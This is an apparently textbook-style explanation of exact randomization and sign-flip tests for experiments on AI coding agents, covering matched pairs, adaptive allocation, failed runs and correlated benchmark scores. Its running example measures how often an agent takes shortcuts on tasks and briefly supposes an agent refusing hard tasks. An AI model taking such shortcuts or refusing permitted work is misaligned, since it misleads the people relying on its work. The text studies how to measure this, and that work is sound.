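Turning a score into a yes or no can discard much of the evidence. In the twelve-task example, three of the five pairs had some shortcut in both episodes, so only two pairs are discordant. Both favour the sentence, but two fair coin tosses land the same way in 2 of 4 equally likely outcomes, so the p-value is 0.5.

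### What a rejection rules out

A small p-value is evidence against the sharp null, but it does not by itself show that the average effect differs from zero. In an earlier example, a sentence lowers nine scores in ten by one point and raises the tenth by nine, so its average effect is zero. With six pairs, the test still rejects the sharp null 53% of the time, and a company would be wrong to read such a result as a fall in the average.

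This problem shrinks with more pairs. With the same sentence, the test rejects in about 12% of experiments with 20 pairs and 6% of experiments with 60. This is because a larger sample nearly always contains some of the rare large increases, which are often absent from a small one.

Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) proved in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that, with yes-or-no outcomes, the exact McNemar test also keeps its false-positive rate for the average null at any sample size. If the p-value is 0.035, the company can therefore also reject the hypothesis that the sentence had no average effect across the episodes in the experiment.

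When the sentence has opposite effects on the two tasks in a pair, the results vary less than the test assumes, which makes false positives rarer. Suppose the sentence would prevent a shortcut on a bug fix and cause one on the migration paired with it. Neither episode contains a shortcut if the bug fix gets the sentence, and both do if the migration gets it. The pair is concordant either way, so it adds no random variation even though the sentence affects both tasks.

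The proof for matched pairs covers experiments in which every episode has a partner, so it does not extend to the weighted combination with a reservoir. Sudijono and colleagues also show by example that the guarantee can fail for other kinds of scores. If the company wants to draw a conclusion about the average from a small experiment, it has a reason to plan a yes-or-no outcome, though it would lose the information in the scores.

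With scores from 0 to 10, tests of the average null rely on large samples. Statisticians often recommend using a studentized statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that, in an experiment without pairs, a studentized statistic keeps the test exact for the sharp null and makes it valid for the average null in large samples. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) warns that without studentizing, the false-positive rate may be too high however large the sample.

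The trouble arises when the groups differ in both size and spread. Suppose an experiment without pairs has 40 treated and 60 control episodes, drawn from a large stream of tasks. The true mean scores are equal, but the variance is 9 with the sentence and 1 without it. The difference in means has a variance of 9/40 + 1/60 = 0.242. Shuffling the conditions mixes the two groups and gives a variance of only about 9/60 + 1/40 = 0.175, so a test based on the plain difference would reject about 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Studentizing corrects this if the standard error uses each group's own variance. Kapelner and Krieger's S²_R pools the two variances, so it does not correct the problem, although the effect is small when only about five tasks remain in the reservoir.

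Matched pairs are less vulnerable because each pair has one episode in each condition. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the plain sign-flip test of the average null is generally conservative in large samples, meaning it rejects a true null less often than the stated level. A suitable studentized statistic brings the rejection rate up to that level.

Dividing the mean difference by the ordinary standard error of the pair differences leaves the p-value unchanged, so that standard error is not suitable for this purpose. The squared differences have the same total in every arrangement, so the standard error shrinks as the mean moves away from zero. The mean and the ratio therefore rank the arrangements in the same order.

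### How large the effect could be

The same test can give a confidence interval. To test whether the sentence changes every score by the same amount τ₀, the engineer subtracts τ₀ from each treated score and runs the test on the adjusted scores. If the hypothesis is true, the adjusted scores are what the treated episodes would have scored without the sentence. The 95% confidence interval contains every τ₀ that the test does not reject at the 5% level.

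For the twelve tasks, the six differences range from −4 to −1. The test can reject τ₀ only if all six adjusted differences have the same sign, which happens when τ₀ is above −1 or below −4. The 95% interval therefore runs from −4 to −1. Without the two unmatched tasks, no value of τ₀ could give a p-value below 0.0625, and the interval would be infinitely wide.

This interval assumes that the sentence has the same effect on every episode, which is doubtful for coding tasks and sometimes impossible. For example, −2 is well inside the interval, but task 7 scored 1 without the sentence, so an effect of −2 would have taken its score to −1, which is off the scale. The interval is better understood as a rough guide to the size of a typical effect.

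One-sided conclusions do not require the assumption that the effect is the same in every episode. Sudijono and colleagues cite a proof by Devin Caughey and colleagues that the randomization test is also valid for hypotheses that put a limit on every effect. If a one-sided test rejects a constant effect of −2 in favour of a larger reduction, the engineer can conclude that the sentence lowered at least one episode's score by more than two points. In a large experiment, the engineer can instead invert a studentized test to get an approximate interval for the average effect.

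A constant effect makes even less sense for yes-or-no outcomes, because an effect of +1 would require every episode to change from no to yes. Wilson solved this problem in August 2026 with an exact interval for the average effect in matched pairs. The interval allows the treatment to help some units and harm others.

Wilson's example has 1,000 pairs. Both units succeed in 100 of them and neither succeeds in 800. Only the treated unit succeeds in 70, and only the control unit in 30. The estimated effect is (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points. Wilson tests whether the treatment caused more successes than it prevented among the treated units by looking for the possible pattern of effects that has no net benefit and is hardest to reject.

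In that pattern, the treatment caused all 100 treated successes in the pairs where both units succeeded and prevented a success in 100 of the pairs where neither did, so the two effects cancel out. Without the treatment, there would have been 300 discordant pairs, split 170 to 130, instead of the observed 70 to 30. That split is more even, but its one-sided p-value is still only 0.012. Because this is the hardest pattern to reject, the test rejects every pattern without a net benefit. A formula identifies the hardest pattern directly, which avoids checking up to 114,101 patterns.

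Repeating this reasoning for other effect sizes and for the control units gives a 90% interval of 0.55 to 7.45 percentage points. The textbook interval, which treats the pairs as a random sample from a larger population, is about 2.4 to 5.6 points. Wilson's interval is about twice as wide, and the biggest reason is that it allows for harmful effects.

If the engineer only wants to test for a zero average effect, the result from Sudijono and colleagues allows the ordinary McNemar test, without considering the hardest pattern. For 70 against 30, this test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.00008. In their simulations, Wilson's method was less powerful than the ordinary test when the outcome was rare, as shortcuts probably are in everyday work, and about as powerful otherwise. Wilson's method is still useful for estimating the size of the effect.

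### False-positive rates in simulations

A common alternative to the exact test is to divide the estimate by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred questions, because the resulting error bars are usually far too small.

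Kapelner and Krieger found a milder version of the problem in sequential matching. For their 2014 design, they simulated 1,000 experiments in each of three settings, with 50 subjects per experiment and no treatment effect. The normal approximation rejected at the 5% level in 7.1% to 7.5% of the experiments, and a version with regression reached 7.8%. The exact test rejected in 5.1% and 4.4% of the experiments in two settings, but in 8.0% in the third.

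That last figure is probably a misprint. Chance error in 1,000 simulations is only about 0.7 percentage points, and the regression version has an unusually low 5.1% in the same setting, so the two numbers may have been swapped. The 2020 paper supports this explanation. It reports 10,000 simulations of each of several settings, with nearly the same design and again 50 subjects. The exact test rejected in 5.0% to 5.5% of those experiments, and the normal approximation in 6.6% to 7.5%.

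Even those exact rates average 5.2%, slightly more than the test should produce. Omitting the +1 may explain the difference. The simulations used 501 random arrangements per test, and with that number a p-value of *c*/*B* would produce false positives 5.2% of the time.

The normal approximation rejects too often partly because it treats the estimated variances as the true ones. With about 22 pairs, this error alone would raise the false-positive rate to roughly 6.3%. The error shrinks as the number of pairs grows. In the 2020 simulations with 100 subjects, the normal approximation's false-positive rates were between 5.5% and 6.2%.

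## Design choices that make the exact test invalid, and their repair

The exact test for the twelve coding tasks assumed that all 64 arrangements of the coin tosses were equally likely and that the software would have formed the same pairs in each one. Some allocation rules break one of these assumptions, and so can events during the experiment, such as episodes that run long or fail. For most faulty rules, rerunning the whole allocation with new coin tosses, instead of flipping the signs of the pairs, repairs the test. Problems caused by the treatment itself need changes to the design.

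### Why flipping signs works

Under the sharp null, the coins do not affect the scores, and the arrival order and covariates are fixed. Suppose the software would form the same *m* pairs and leave the same *n*_R tasks unmatched however the coins landed. The proof takes three steps.

1. Each pair depends on one toss, and each unmatched task has a toss of its own. These tosses are fair and independent, so all *N* = 2^(*m* + *n*_R) assignments are equally likely.
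2. The scores and the pairs are the same under every assignment, so the analyst can compute the test statistic for each one. The real experiment picked one of these *N* values at random.
3. The p-value of an assignment is the share of the *N* values at least as extreme as its own. If the analyst ranks the values from the most extreme down, the one in place *k* has a p-value of at least *k*/*N*. At most 5% of the assignments can therefore have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the chance that the experiment picked one of them is at most 5%.

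If the analyst keeps the number of treated unmatched tasks fixed, the list of assignments is shorter, but they are still equally likely and the same argument applies. Strictly, the pairs only have to stay the same under the flips the test makes, not under every possible sequence of coin tosses.

The proof does not depend on how similar the two tasks in a pair are. A bad match makes the pair difference noisier but does not change the false-positive rate.

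### Fixed pairs and fair tosses

Matching on covariates alone keeps the pairs fixed. Morrison's definition of a reservoir design requires the decision to pair a new unit or toss a coin for it to be a deterministic function of the covariates seen so far. Breaking ties at random between two equally close partners is also harmless, because the tie-break is independent of the coins that assign the treatment.

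The tosses must also be fair and independent, and some designs override some of them to keep the groups equal in size. The dynamic threshold in *Rematching on-the-fly* comes with a rule of this kind, which in the simulations let the two groups differ by at most four units. If the first four tasks were all too different to pair and all got the sentence about logging, a fifth unmatched task would go to the control group without a toss. All five could never get the sentence, but a test that treats every toss as free would include that arrangement.

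An engineer with a backlog of tasks might do something similar by hand, tossing all the coins, seeing that most of the long tasks got the sentence, and tossing again. This is legitimate if the engineer sets a rule beforehand for what counts as uneven. *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (2012) explains that the test should then simulate only the assignments the rule accepts, and that the rule must accept enough of them. With six pairs there are 64 patterns of signs, and if the rule accepts only six, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/6, or 0.33.

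### Weights learned from the scores

The later method of Kapelner and Krieger uses the scores of earlier units to decide how much weight each covariate gets. In the simpler of its two versions, the sign-flip test remains exact even though these scores come from the experiment itself. That version correlates the raw scores with the covariates without using the treatment assignments. Under the sharp null, the raw scores would have been the same under any assignment, so the weights and the pairs would have been the same too.

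The stepwise version, by contrast, subtracts the current estimate of the treatment effect from the treated units' scores before estimating the weights. Kapelner and Krieger do this because chance differences between the groups would otherwise make the early weights noisier. They nevertheless state that in both versions the weights stay the same under every assignment, because they come from a regression of fixed scores on fixed covariates.

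That claim is wrong for the stepwise version. Even if the treatment does nothing, its estimated effect is rarely exactly zero, and the estimate changes with the coin flips. Here are the adjusted scores for four invented earlier tasks under two possible assignments.

| Task | Past shortcut rate | Module size | Score | Adjusted score if 1 and 4 had the sentence | Adjusted score if 3 and 4 had the sentence |
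|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Small | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Low | Large | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | High | Small | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | High | Large | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the first assignment, both groups have a mean of 3, so the estimated effect is zero and the scores do not change. Past rate explains 80% of their variation and module size 20%. In the second, the treated tasks have a mean of 5 and the controls 1. The software subtracts 4 from each treated score, after which module size explains all the variation. The coin flips could therefore change which partner a new task gets if it shares its past rate with one waiting task and its module size with another.

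The R package makes a smaller adjustment than the paper describes. In the source file *A Sequential Design*, the regression that estimates the effect has no intercept, so it removes only half the difference between groups of equal size. In the second assignment above, the two covariates would then tie at 50% each, but the weights still depend on the coin flips.

Kapelner and Krieger chose not to adjust the covariates for the assignment because, they write, doing so would invalidate the test. The same objection applies to adjusting the scores.

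The mistake made no visible difference in their simulations. They ran 10,000 experiments without a treatment effect in each of 16 settings, which varied the sample size (50 or 100), the covariates and the test statistic. After stepwise matching, the randomization test rejected at the 5% level in 4.95% to 5.67% of experiments, averaging 5.21%. The average was 5.22% after matching on covariates alone, where the pairs cannot depend on the coin flips, and 5.09% with weights from raw scores, so the small excess over 5% probably has a cause other than the mistake.

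A likely reason is that matching began only after 35% of the subjects had arrived, when a few different tosses would change the estimated effect only slightly. The simulations also used only two well-behaved covariates. They suggest that the test is nearly valid, though not exact, in such conditions, but it could be less accurate in small experiments with many covariates. An engineer who wants guaranteed exactness can use the raw-score version. The stepwise version is still available. CRAN released the package again on 19 August 2026, and the release notes list no change to what users can do with it.

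Raw-score weights keep the pairs fixed only under the hypothesis of no effect. To build a confidence interval, the analyst also tests hypotheses such as "the sentence lowers every score by two points". Under that hypothesis, the raw scores depend on the coin flips, and so do the weights. The usual interval from flipping signs is then only approximate. Matching on covariates alone keeps the interval exact if the effect is constant.

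### Breaking up earlier pairs

Re-pairing, in which the software breaks up a pair when a better partner arrives, causes a more serious problem, which an invented example with four tasks can show. The software matches tasks on past shortcut rate. At each arrival, it chooses the pairs with the smallest total gap in that rate and never pairs two tasks that had the same condition.

| Task | Past shortcut rate (%) | What the software does | Condition if the coin shows heads | Condition if it shows tails | Score |
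|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Tosses a coin | Sentence | Control | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | Pairs it with 1 | Control | Sentence | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | Breaks up 1 and 2, and pairs 3 with 2 | Sentence | Control | 5 |
| 4 | 28 | Pairs 4 with 3, and 1 with 2 again | Control | Sentence | 2 |

The final pairs are 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. If the coin showed heads, the pair differences are +2 and +3, which add up to 5. Flipping each sign separately gives four sums: 5, 1, −1 and −5. Two of the four are at least as extreme as the actual sum, which gives a p-value of 0.5. This is too small because the software tossed only one coin for both pairs. The sum could only have been 5 or −5, so the correct p-value is 1.

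The 2014 rule, with a cutoff of 15 points, would have formed the same final pairs. It would have matched task 2 with task 1, tossed a second coin for task 3 because no unmatched task was waiting, and matched task 4 with task 3. Flipping the signs would then be correct. To know which test is valid, the analyst therefore needs to know how the software formed the pairs as well as what the final pairs were.

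In a larger experiment, the same mistake can produce a small p-value even when the sentence has no effect. Suppose the engineer keeps separate reservoirs for bug fixes, new features and migrations, and four tasks arrive in each with the pattern above. Suppose also that the reviewer becomes more lenient over time, so that the earlier task in every final pair gets the higher score. In each reservoir, one toss decides whether the sentence always goes to the earlier task or always to the later one. If the three tosses agree, which happens a quarter of the time, all six differences have the same sign and the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. A test at the 5% level would therefore reject in 25% of experiments in which the sentence had no effect. The three tosses allow only eight assignments, so the correct p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

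*Rematching on-the-fly* notes that with no cutoff at all, re-pairing would be deterministic. A strict cutoff means more coin tosses, but their results can then change the pairs. Suppose two tasks were too far apart to match, so each got its own toss. If only one got the sentence, the software may pair them later, when the cutoff is looser. If both tosses had come out the same, it would have to find other partners for them. The flipped arrangements would then belong to experiments with different pairs.

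### Rerunning the allocation

A more general test does not require the pairs to stay the same. The analyst runs the allocation program again from the first task, with new coin tosses, and lets it form whatever pairs it forms:

1. Keep the scores, the arrival order and the covariates as recorded.
2. Start the program with an empty reservoir and new tosses. If its rule uses earlier scores, give it the recorded ones.
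3. Calculate the statistic from the new assignments and the new pairs, exactly as in the real analysis.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate the p-value as for randomly sampled arrangements, counting the real experiment as one of the runs.

Under the sharp null, the real experiment was one run of this program on these inputs, so it is no more likely than any rerun to give an extreme result, and the test is exact. For the four tasks above, every rerun gives a sum of 5 or −5, so the p-value is 1 even if the analyst doesn't notice that there was only one toss.

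The test works only if the engineer has stored what the program used. This includes the covariates as they stood when each task arrived, since someone may have corrected them later, and when each score became available. It also includes the version of the code and any random draws other than the coins, such as the random pairs of earlier tasks that Kapelner and Krieger's later method uses to set its cutoff. The coins should have their own random-number generator. Otherwise, a different toss could change how many numbers the program draws for other purposes, and the stored draws would no longer match the steps they were made for. Before trusting the reruns, the engineer should feed in the original tosses and check that the program reproduces the original assignments.

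Medical statisticians have used this method for trials that adapt as they go. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a 2020 review, calls it a re-randomization test and credits Simon and Simon (2011) with general conditions under which it controls the false-positive rate. Some of these trials send more patients to the treatment that has done better so far, and a company's software could do the same with two versions of an instruction. *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses* found too many false positives in such trials when patients changed over time and the test treated every sequence of assignments as equally likely, even though some were very unlikely or impossible. *Rematching on-the-fly* also used the right test for re-pairing, with simulations that drew 500,000 sequences from each design while keeping the covariates and the order of enrolment fixed.

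A confidence interval requires one more step if the allocation uses scores. To test whether the sentence lowers every score by two points, the analyst first works out what each episode would have scored without it. In each rerun, the program should receive that score, minus two if the new tosses assign the sentence to that episode.

Rerunning the assignment program does not help when the design has too little randomness. If the program makes every assignment deterministically, all the reruns are identical and the p-value is always 1. Nair and Janson (2023) point this out in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* and offer a different test that can still detect effects in such data. Their test assumes that an outcome depends only on the unit's own treatment and circumstances, not on what came before, so a gradual change in the reviewer's standards could make its results misleading.

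Their method also handles questions that a plain rerun cannot. A company might try three sentences at once and want to compare only the first two. The hypothesis that these two have the same effect does not specify how an episode with the third sentence would have scored under either of them. The analyst can keep those episodes fixed and reshuffle only the first two sentences. Each reshuffled assignment is weighted by the probability that the real program would have produced it, divided by the probability that the reshuffling would have.

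### When the treatment makes episodes longer

The sharp null for shortcuts concerns only the shortcut score. A sentence about logging could leave every score unchanged and still make the agent work longer, for instance by getting it to document each step. The extra time can make the pairs depend on the coins in a way that neither flipping nor rerunning corrects.

The simplest case involves weights learned from scores. If the sentence delays an episode by an hour, its score may be missing when the next task arrives, and the software then calculates different weights. An early version of Kapelner and Krieger's package avoided this by not admitting a new subject until the previous one had a score. Kapelner's *Sequential Experimental Design via Matching on-the-Fly* documents a development version that accepts scores whenever they become available. This is more practical for long episodes, but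 it lets the treatment influence the matching through its effect on running time. A rerun does not solve this, because the logs record when each episode finished under the condition it got, but not when it would have finished under the other.

A fixed delay solves this. If every episode and its review must end within two days, the software can update the weights each night using only episodes that started at least two days earlier, so the same scores are available however the coins land. Estimating the weights from old logs before the experiment is even simpler.

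The treatment can also change which task arrives next, which makes even matching on covariates alone unsafe. Suppose a user's first task scores 5 with or without the sentence. If the agent is slow, the user follows up with an easy task that would score 1 under either condition. If the agent is fast, the user follows up with a hard task that would score 9 under either condition. The covariates do not distinguish the easy task from the hard one, so the software pairs the follow-up with the first task in both cases.

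If the first task gets the sentence, the agent is slow and the easy follow-up is the control, so the pair difference is 5 − 1 = +4. If the first task is the control, the agent is fast and the hard follow-up gets the sentence, so the difference is 9 − 5 = +4. The sentence changes no task's score, but every such pair has a difference of +4, and six of them always give a p-value of 0.031.

No rerun can reconstruct the requests that the user would have sent. Nair and Janson likewise note that rerunning the allocation with the circumstances held fixed is not enough when earlier treatments influence later circumstances. An engineer can avoid the problem by taking tasks from a list that existed before the experiment, or from people who never see the agent's work, such as customers who file bug reports. If users do respond to the agent, the engineer can toss one coin for each user and treat everything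 that user sends as a single unit, so that later requests are part of the outcome. Episodes that share a server or a memory can also affect one another, which raises related problems.

### Failed and refused runs

Some episodes end without a normal score because the agent crashes, runs out of time or refuses the task. Leaving them out can make the exact test invalid, because the treatment may have caused the failure.

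Suppose half of the tasks are hard and score 8, the other half are easy and score 2, and the sentence changes none of these scores but makes the agent refuse half of the hard tasks. With 100 episodes in each group, the control group has a mean of 5. The treated group loses 25 hard episodes, and the remaining 75 have a mean of (25 × 8 + 50 × 2)/75 = 4. The sentence appears to reduce shortcuts by one point because it removed some of the episodes most prone to them.

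Dropping the partner of each refused episode as well would fix this example if both members of every pair were equally hard, because the two groups would then lose the same kinds of task. But refusals may depend on something the covariates don't capture. Suppose that in each pair one task would score 10 and the other 6, with or without the sentence, and that the agent refuses the task that would score 10 whenever it comes with the sentence. The pair is dropped if the coin assigns the sentence to that task, so every remaining pair has a difference of 6 − 10 = −4. Each remaining pair therefore seems to show a large benefit, and six of them give a p-value of 0.031.

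The sign-flip test remains exact for the broader hypothesis that the sentence affects neither the scores nor whether an episode finishes, because the same pairs would then drop out however the coins landed. Rejecting this hypothesis would be evidence that the sentence had some effect, but it might have caused refusals without making the agent more honest.

It is better to keep every assigned episode and decide beforehand how to score the ones that fail. A refusal contains no shortcut, so a score of 0 is reasonable if the question is how many shortcuts the agent takes. The company should then report the rate of finished tasks alongside the shortcut score, since an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. For episodes that crash before the reviewer can judge them, the engineer can run the analysis twice, first giving all missing treated episodes a 10 and all missing controls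 a 0, and then the reverse. If both analyses lead to the same conclusion, the missing scores do not affect it.

Retrying a failed run until it succeeds is another way of dropping failures. If the sentence makes hard runs fail more often, more of the final scores in the treatment group than in the control group will come from lucky attempts. A retry is safer if the cause of the failure is clearly outside the experiment, such as a power cut, and the person who approves the retry cannot see the run's condition. The engineer can also make retries part of the treatment by allowing each episode up to three attempts and scoring the final result.

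A missing record can mean a zero outcome, as when a monitoring tool writes a log entry only if it detects a shortcut. Ferman and Finamor analyse this kind of data in experiments that take outcomes from official registers. Treating missing records as zeros is fine as long as the register contains every nonzero outcome and the treatment does not affect how the analyst links records to people. Ferman and Finamor advise against basing the estimate's weights on the number of nonzero records, because the treatment may change that number. For the coding agent, this rules out giving more weight to task families with more logged shortcuts during the experiment.

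### Choices made after seeing the scores

The proof also assumes that the analyst would have used the same statistic, scorer and pairs if the coins had landed differently. An analyst who chooses any of these after seeing the results can break this assumption without altering the data.

The choice of partners can change the p-value, as the six pairs at the beginning of the subject show. All six differences were negative, with a sum of −16 and a p-value of 0.031. If the engineer had swapped the control episodes of the second and third pairs, their differences would have been −4 and +1 instead of −2 and −1. The sum would still be −16, but four of the 64 sign patterns would be at least that extreme, giving a p-value of 0.0625. There are 720 ways to pair six treated episodes with six controls, so an engineer who chose the matching covariates after seeing the scores could search many of these pairings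 for a significant result.

Trying several scorers causes the same problem. If five scorers gave independent results and there were no effect, the chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.05 or less could be as high as 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Real scorers agree to some extent, so the true figure is lower by an unknown amount. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant is a similar mistake that requires its own methods to correct.

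The simplest protection is to fix these choices in a written plan. If the engineer wants to use all five scorers, the randomization test can account for this. The engineer computes all five p-values for the actual assignment and keeps the smallest. The software then does the same for every other possible arrangement, as if it had been the real one. The final p-value is the share of all arrangements whose smallest p-value is at least as small as that of the actual assignment. The test is exact again because it now includes the search for the best scorer, provided the engineer includes every scorer that was tried.

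### Pairs from old logs

When an engineer forms pairs from old logs, where no coin toss decided which tasks got the sentence, the quality of the matches affects the validity of the sign-flip test as well as its precision. If staff added the sentence more often to riskier tasks, the treated tasks will on average be slightly riskier than their partners, a bias that runs in the same direction across pairs.

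Jin (October 2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, worked out when this bias is small enough to ignore. The paper studies matching that gives each treated unit its own control and minimizes the total squared distance between partners. With up to three continuous covariates, the sign-flip test of the mean difference is valid in large samples. With four, the test can reject too often even if the treatment affects nobody, no matter how large the sample.

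The limit arises because, in Jin's counterexample, the bias left by imperfect matches shrinks roughly like *n*^(−2/*d*) for *n* units and *d* covariates, while chance error shrinks like *n*^(−1/2). With two covariates, multiplying the sample by 100 divides the bias by 100 and the chance error by 10, so the bias soon becomes negligible. With four, both fall by a factor of 10, so the bias stays the same size relative to the chance error. With more than four, the bias falls more slowly than the chance error, so a larger sample makes the problem worse.

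Even the result for three covariates holds only if the covariates include everything that influenced both the use of the sentence and the score, controls outnumber treated units among tasks of every kind, and expected scores change smoothly with the covariates. In Jin's simulations, with 500 to 5,000 units, confidence intervals came close to their stated 95% coverage with up to three covariates and fell short with four or six, which agrees with the theory.

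Matching old episodes on past shortcut rate, module size, request length and code age already uses four covariates. In an experiment with coin tosses, matching on these four could at worst produce loose pairs, and the sign-flip test would remain exact with twelve tasks.

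## Where independence fails when one model is evaluated many times

The sign-flip test is also valid when scores depend on one another, as they often do when one model produces them all. It needs independent coin tosses, not independent scores, because under the sharp null the scores would be the same however the coins landed. If a reviewer is harsh all week, every score rises, but the coin tosses still determine which episode in each pair had the sentence about logging.

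Many other tests and confidence intervals treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. Zhang and Zhao note that this approach usually also assumes something about distributions, such as that the units are independent and identically distributed. The assumption lets the analyst draw conclusions about prompts outside the experiment, but it is often false.

Suppose an engineer writes four templates for coding tasks and fills in each one ten times to make 40 prompts. The engineer runs each prompt twice and flips a coin to decide which run gets the sentence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the ten pair differences within a template are all equal: −3 in the first template, −1 in the second, −2 in the third and +2 in the fourth. The average is −1.

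| Calculation | What it treats as independent | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of each prompt's difference separately | 40 coin tosses | 0.003 |
| Ordinary *t* test | 40 prompts | 0.002 |
| Flip all ten signs in a template together | 4 templates | 0.5 |

The p-value of 0.003 is correct for the sharp null and is strong evidence that the sentence affected at least one of these 40 prompts. The *t* test is meant to show that the sentence lowers the average score on prompts of this kind in general. It overstates the evidence for that, because the engineer sampled only four templates and one of them showed the opposite effect. Flipping signs by template gives 16 patterns, and eight of them have a total at least as far from zero as the observed total. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about what a fifth template would show.

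*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation in scores. If many episodes share any one of these sources, their scores can be correlated.

### Prompts from the same template

A comparison of two models on a benchmark usually involves no random assignment, so the sign-flip test requires the paired differences to be independent and symmetric about zero. Differences on related tasks are not independent, because a model that makes a mistake on one task will probably make the same mistake on its variants.

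Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *FDE-Bench*, dealt with this by keeping each family of tasks together in the test. Their benchmark has 136 tasks in which an agent configures software so that it runs properly, grouped into 14 families of 3 to 18 tasks, such as fixing failed builds or setting up alerts. To compare two models, the test reverses the signs of all the differences in a family together, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sign patterns.

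Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 102 tasks and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solved 72. Only 24 of the 16,384 patterns gave a gap of 30 or more tasks in either direction, so the p-value is 0.0015. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 99 tasks, three fewer than Gemini 3.6 Flash. A gap of three or more occurred in 9,728 patterns, so the p-value is 0.59.

Without randomization to justify it, this test assumes that if the two models were equally good, each family's results would have been just as likely with the models' names swapped. The test allows any dependence between tasks in the same family but assumes that the families are independent of each other. That may be too optimistic here, because 56 of the tasks, spread over several families, use Kubernetes. A model that handles Kubernetes badly could do worse in all of those families.

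Another common mistake is to count several judgements of one answer as separate observations. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a model graded students' chemistry answers with and without five worked examples. Adding the examples changed 54 of its 819 decisions from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. McNemar's test on these decisions would give a p-value of about 0.02. But each student's answer accounted for six to eight decisions, and if the model misreads an answer, it may get several of them wrong. *Autorubric* therefore reports the improvement without a test. A sign-flip test that flipped the signs for all the decisions about one answer together would have allowed for this dependence.

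Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 23 models to each of 390 prompts and measured how similar they were. Each set of 50 answers makes 1,225 pairs, but the researchers averaged the pairs' similarities into one number and used the prompt as the unit, so their main tests had 390 observations instead of hundreds of thousands. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from two different models averaged 0.750, and answers from two different people 0.657. Asking one model 50 times is therefore a poor substitute for asking 50 people. The repeated answers give a more precise measure of the model's behaviour on that prompt, but little information about its behaviour on others.

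An analysis that accounts for correlation within groups can have little power when there are few groups. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of programs that 13 models wrote in seven languages. Because results for the same problem are correlated across languages, they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole problems. One of their two sets has only ten problems, and they acknowledge that this leaves the tests little power, even though each model could submit up to 70 programs.

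### One seed for a whole run

Scores can also be correlated because of a setting that nobody considers part of the experiment. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured the effects of such settings and proposed a set of tests, called TARE, to account for them. They ran seven open models on a security benchmark of 400 cases, each ending in a yes-or-no verdict. Their server handled one request at a time and always picked the most likely next token. When they repeated a run with the same settings on the same server, every verdict was the same.

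The next experiment kept the model, tasks and server the same and changed only the hash seed, a number that the programming language Python uses when it stores collections of items. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the seed altered 14.2% of the verdicts on average and 17.0% at most (68 of the 400 cases). For the other six models, the averages ranged from 2.3% to 9.5%.

Most of this variation did not show in the overall rate of "yes" verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The overall rate never moved by more than five percentage points. For Gemma 3 27B, two seeds gave the same overall rate but different verdicts in 7% of the cases.

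The seed affected the verdict by changing the order in which the model saw its tools. Bounite and Iklassov made 20,770 comparisons, each between two runs of the same case under different seeds. In 5,439 of these, the tools happened to be in the same order, and the verdict never differed. It differed in 1,313 of the other 15,331.

Fixing the seed or sorting the tools by name makes a result reproducible, but only by repeating one arbitrary choice. With Llama 3.1 8B, there were 193 "yes" verdicts when the tools were listed alphabetically and 118 when the order was reversed. An engineer who used only one of these orders would get the same result every time and might never discover that the other gives a different one.

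### Why one seed makes the error too small

If cases vary independently, a short calculation shows how much the overall rate should vary from run to run. Suppose a case ends in "yes" with probability *p*. Two runs disagree on it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With *C* cases, *K* runs and an average disagreement of *D*, the variance of the overall rate is therefore

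*D* / (2*CK*).

Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts differed between two random tool orders in 13.6% of cases. For one run of 400 cases, the formula gives a variance of 0.136/800, so the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points.

When the whole run used one hash seed, the variance was on average 1.7 times what independence predicts across the seven models. One seed sets the tool order in all 400 cases, so their verdicts can shift together. In simulations with independent cases, a ratio this high occurred only 1.6% of the time. If the variance is this much higher than predicted, the true standard error is about 1.3 times the calculated one. Under a normal approximation, a test at the 5% level would then give false positives about 13% of the time.

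Bounite and Iklassov fixed this by shuffling the tools separately for each case. They combine a random number, called a key, with the case's name to set the order of its tools. With the same key, changing the hash seed altered no verdicts for any of the seven models. With different keys, the variance was 0.9 times the prediction. They calculated that figure from three models. For the same three, the ratio under a single seed works out at about 2.0, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

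### Three tests of the same change

Bounite and Iklassov next considered several tests of whether a small change to the prompt affected the verdicts. The tests differ in what they treat as random.

| Test | Runs per condition | What the test rearranges | Null hypothesis | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization test | 6, each with its own key | Which 6 of the 12 runs had the change (924 ways) | The change affects nothing, so a changed run is just another draw | 2/924 = 0.002 |
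| Matched-key test | 8, with the same 8 keys in both conditions | The signs of the 8 differences (256 ways) | The differences are independent and symmetric about zero | 2/256 = 0.008 |
| McNemar's test | 1 | The direction of each changed verdict | Each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, independently | 2/2ᵈ for *d* changed verdicts |

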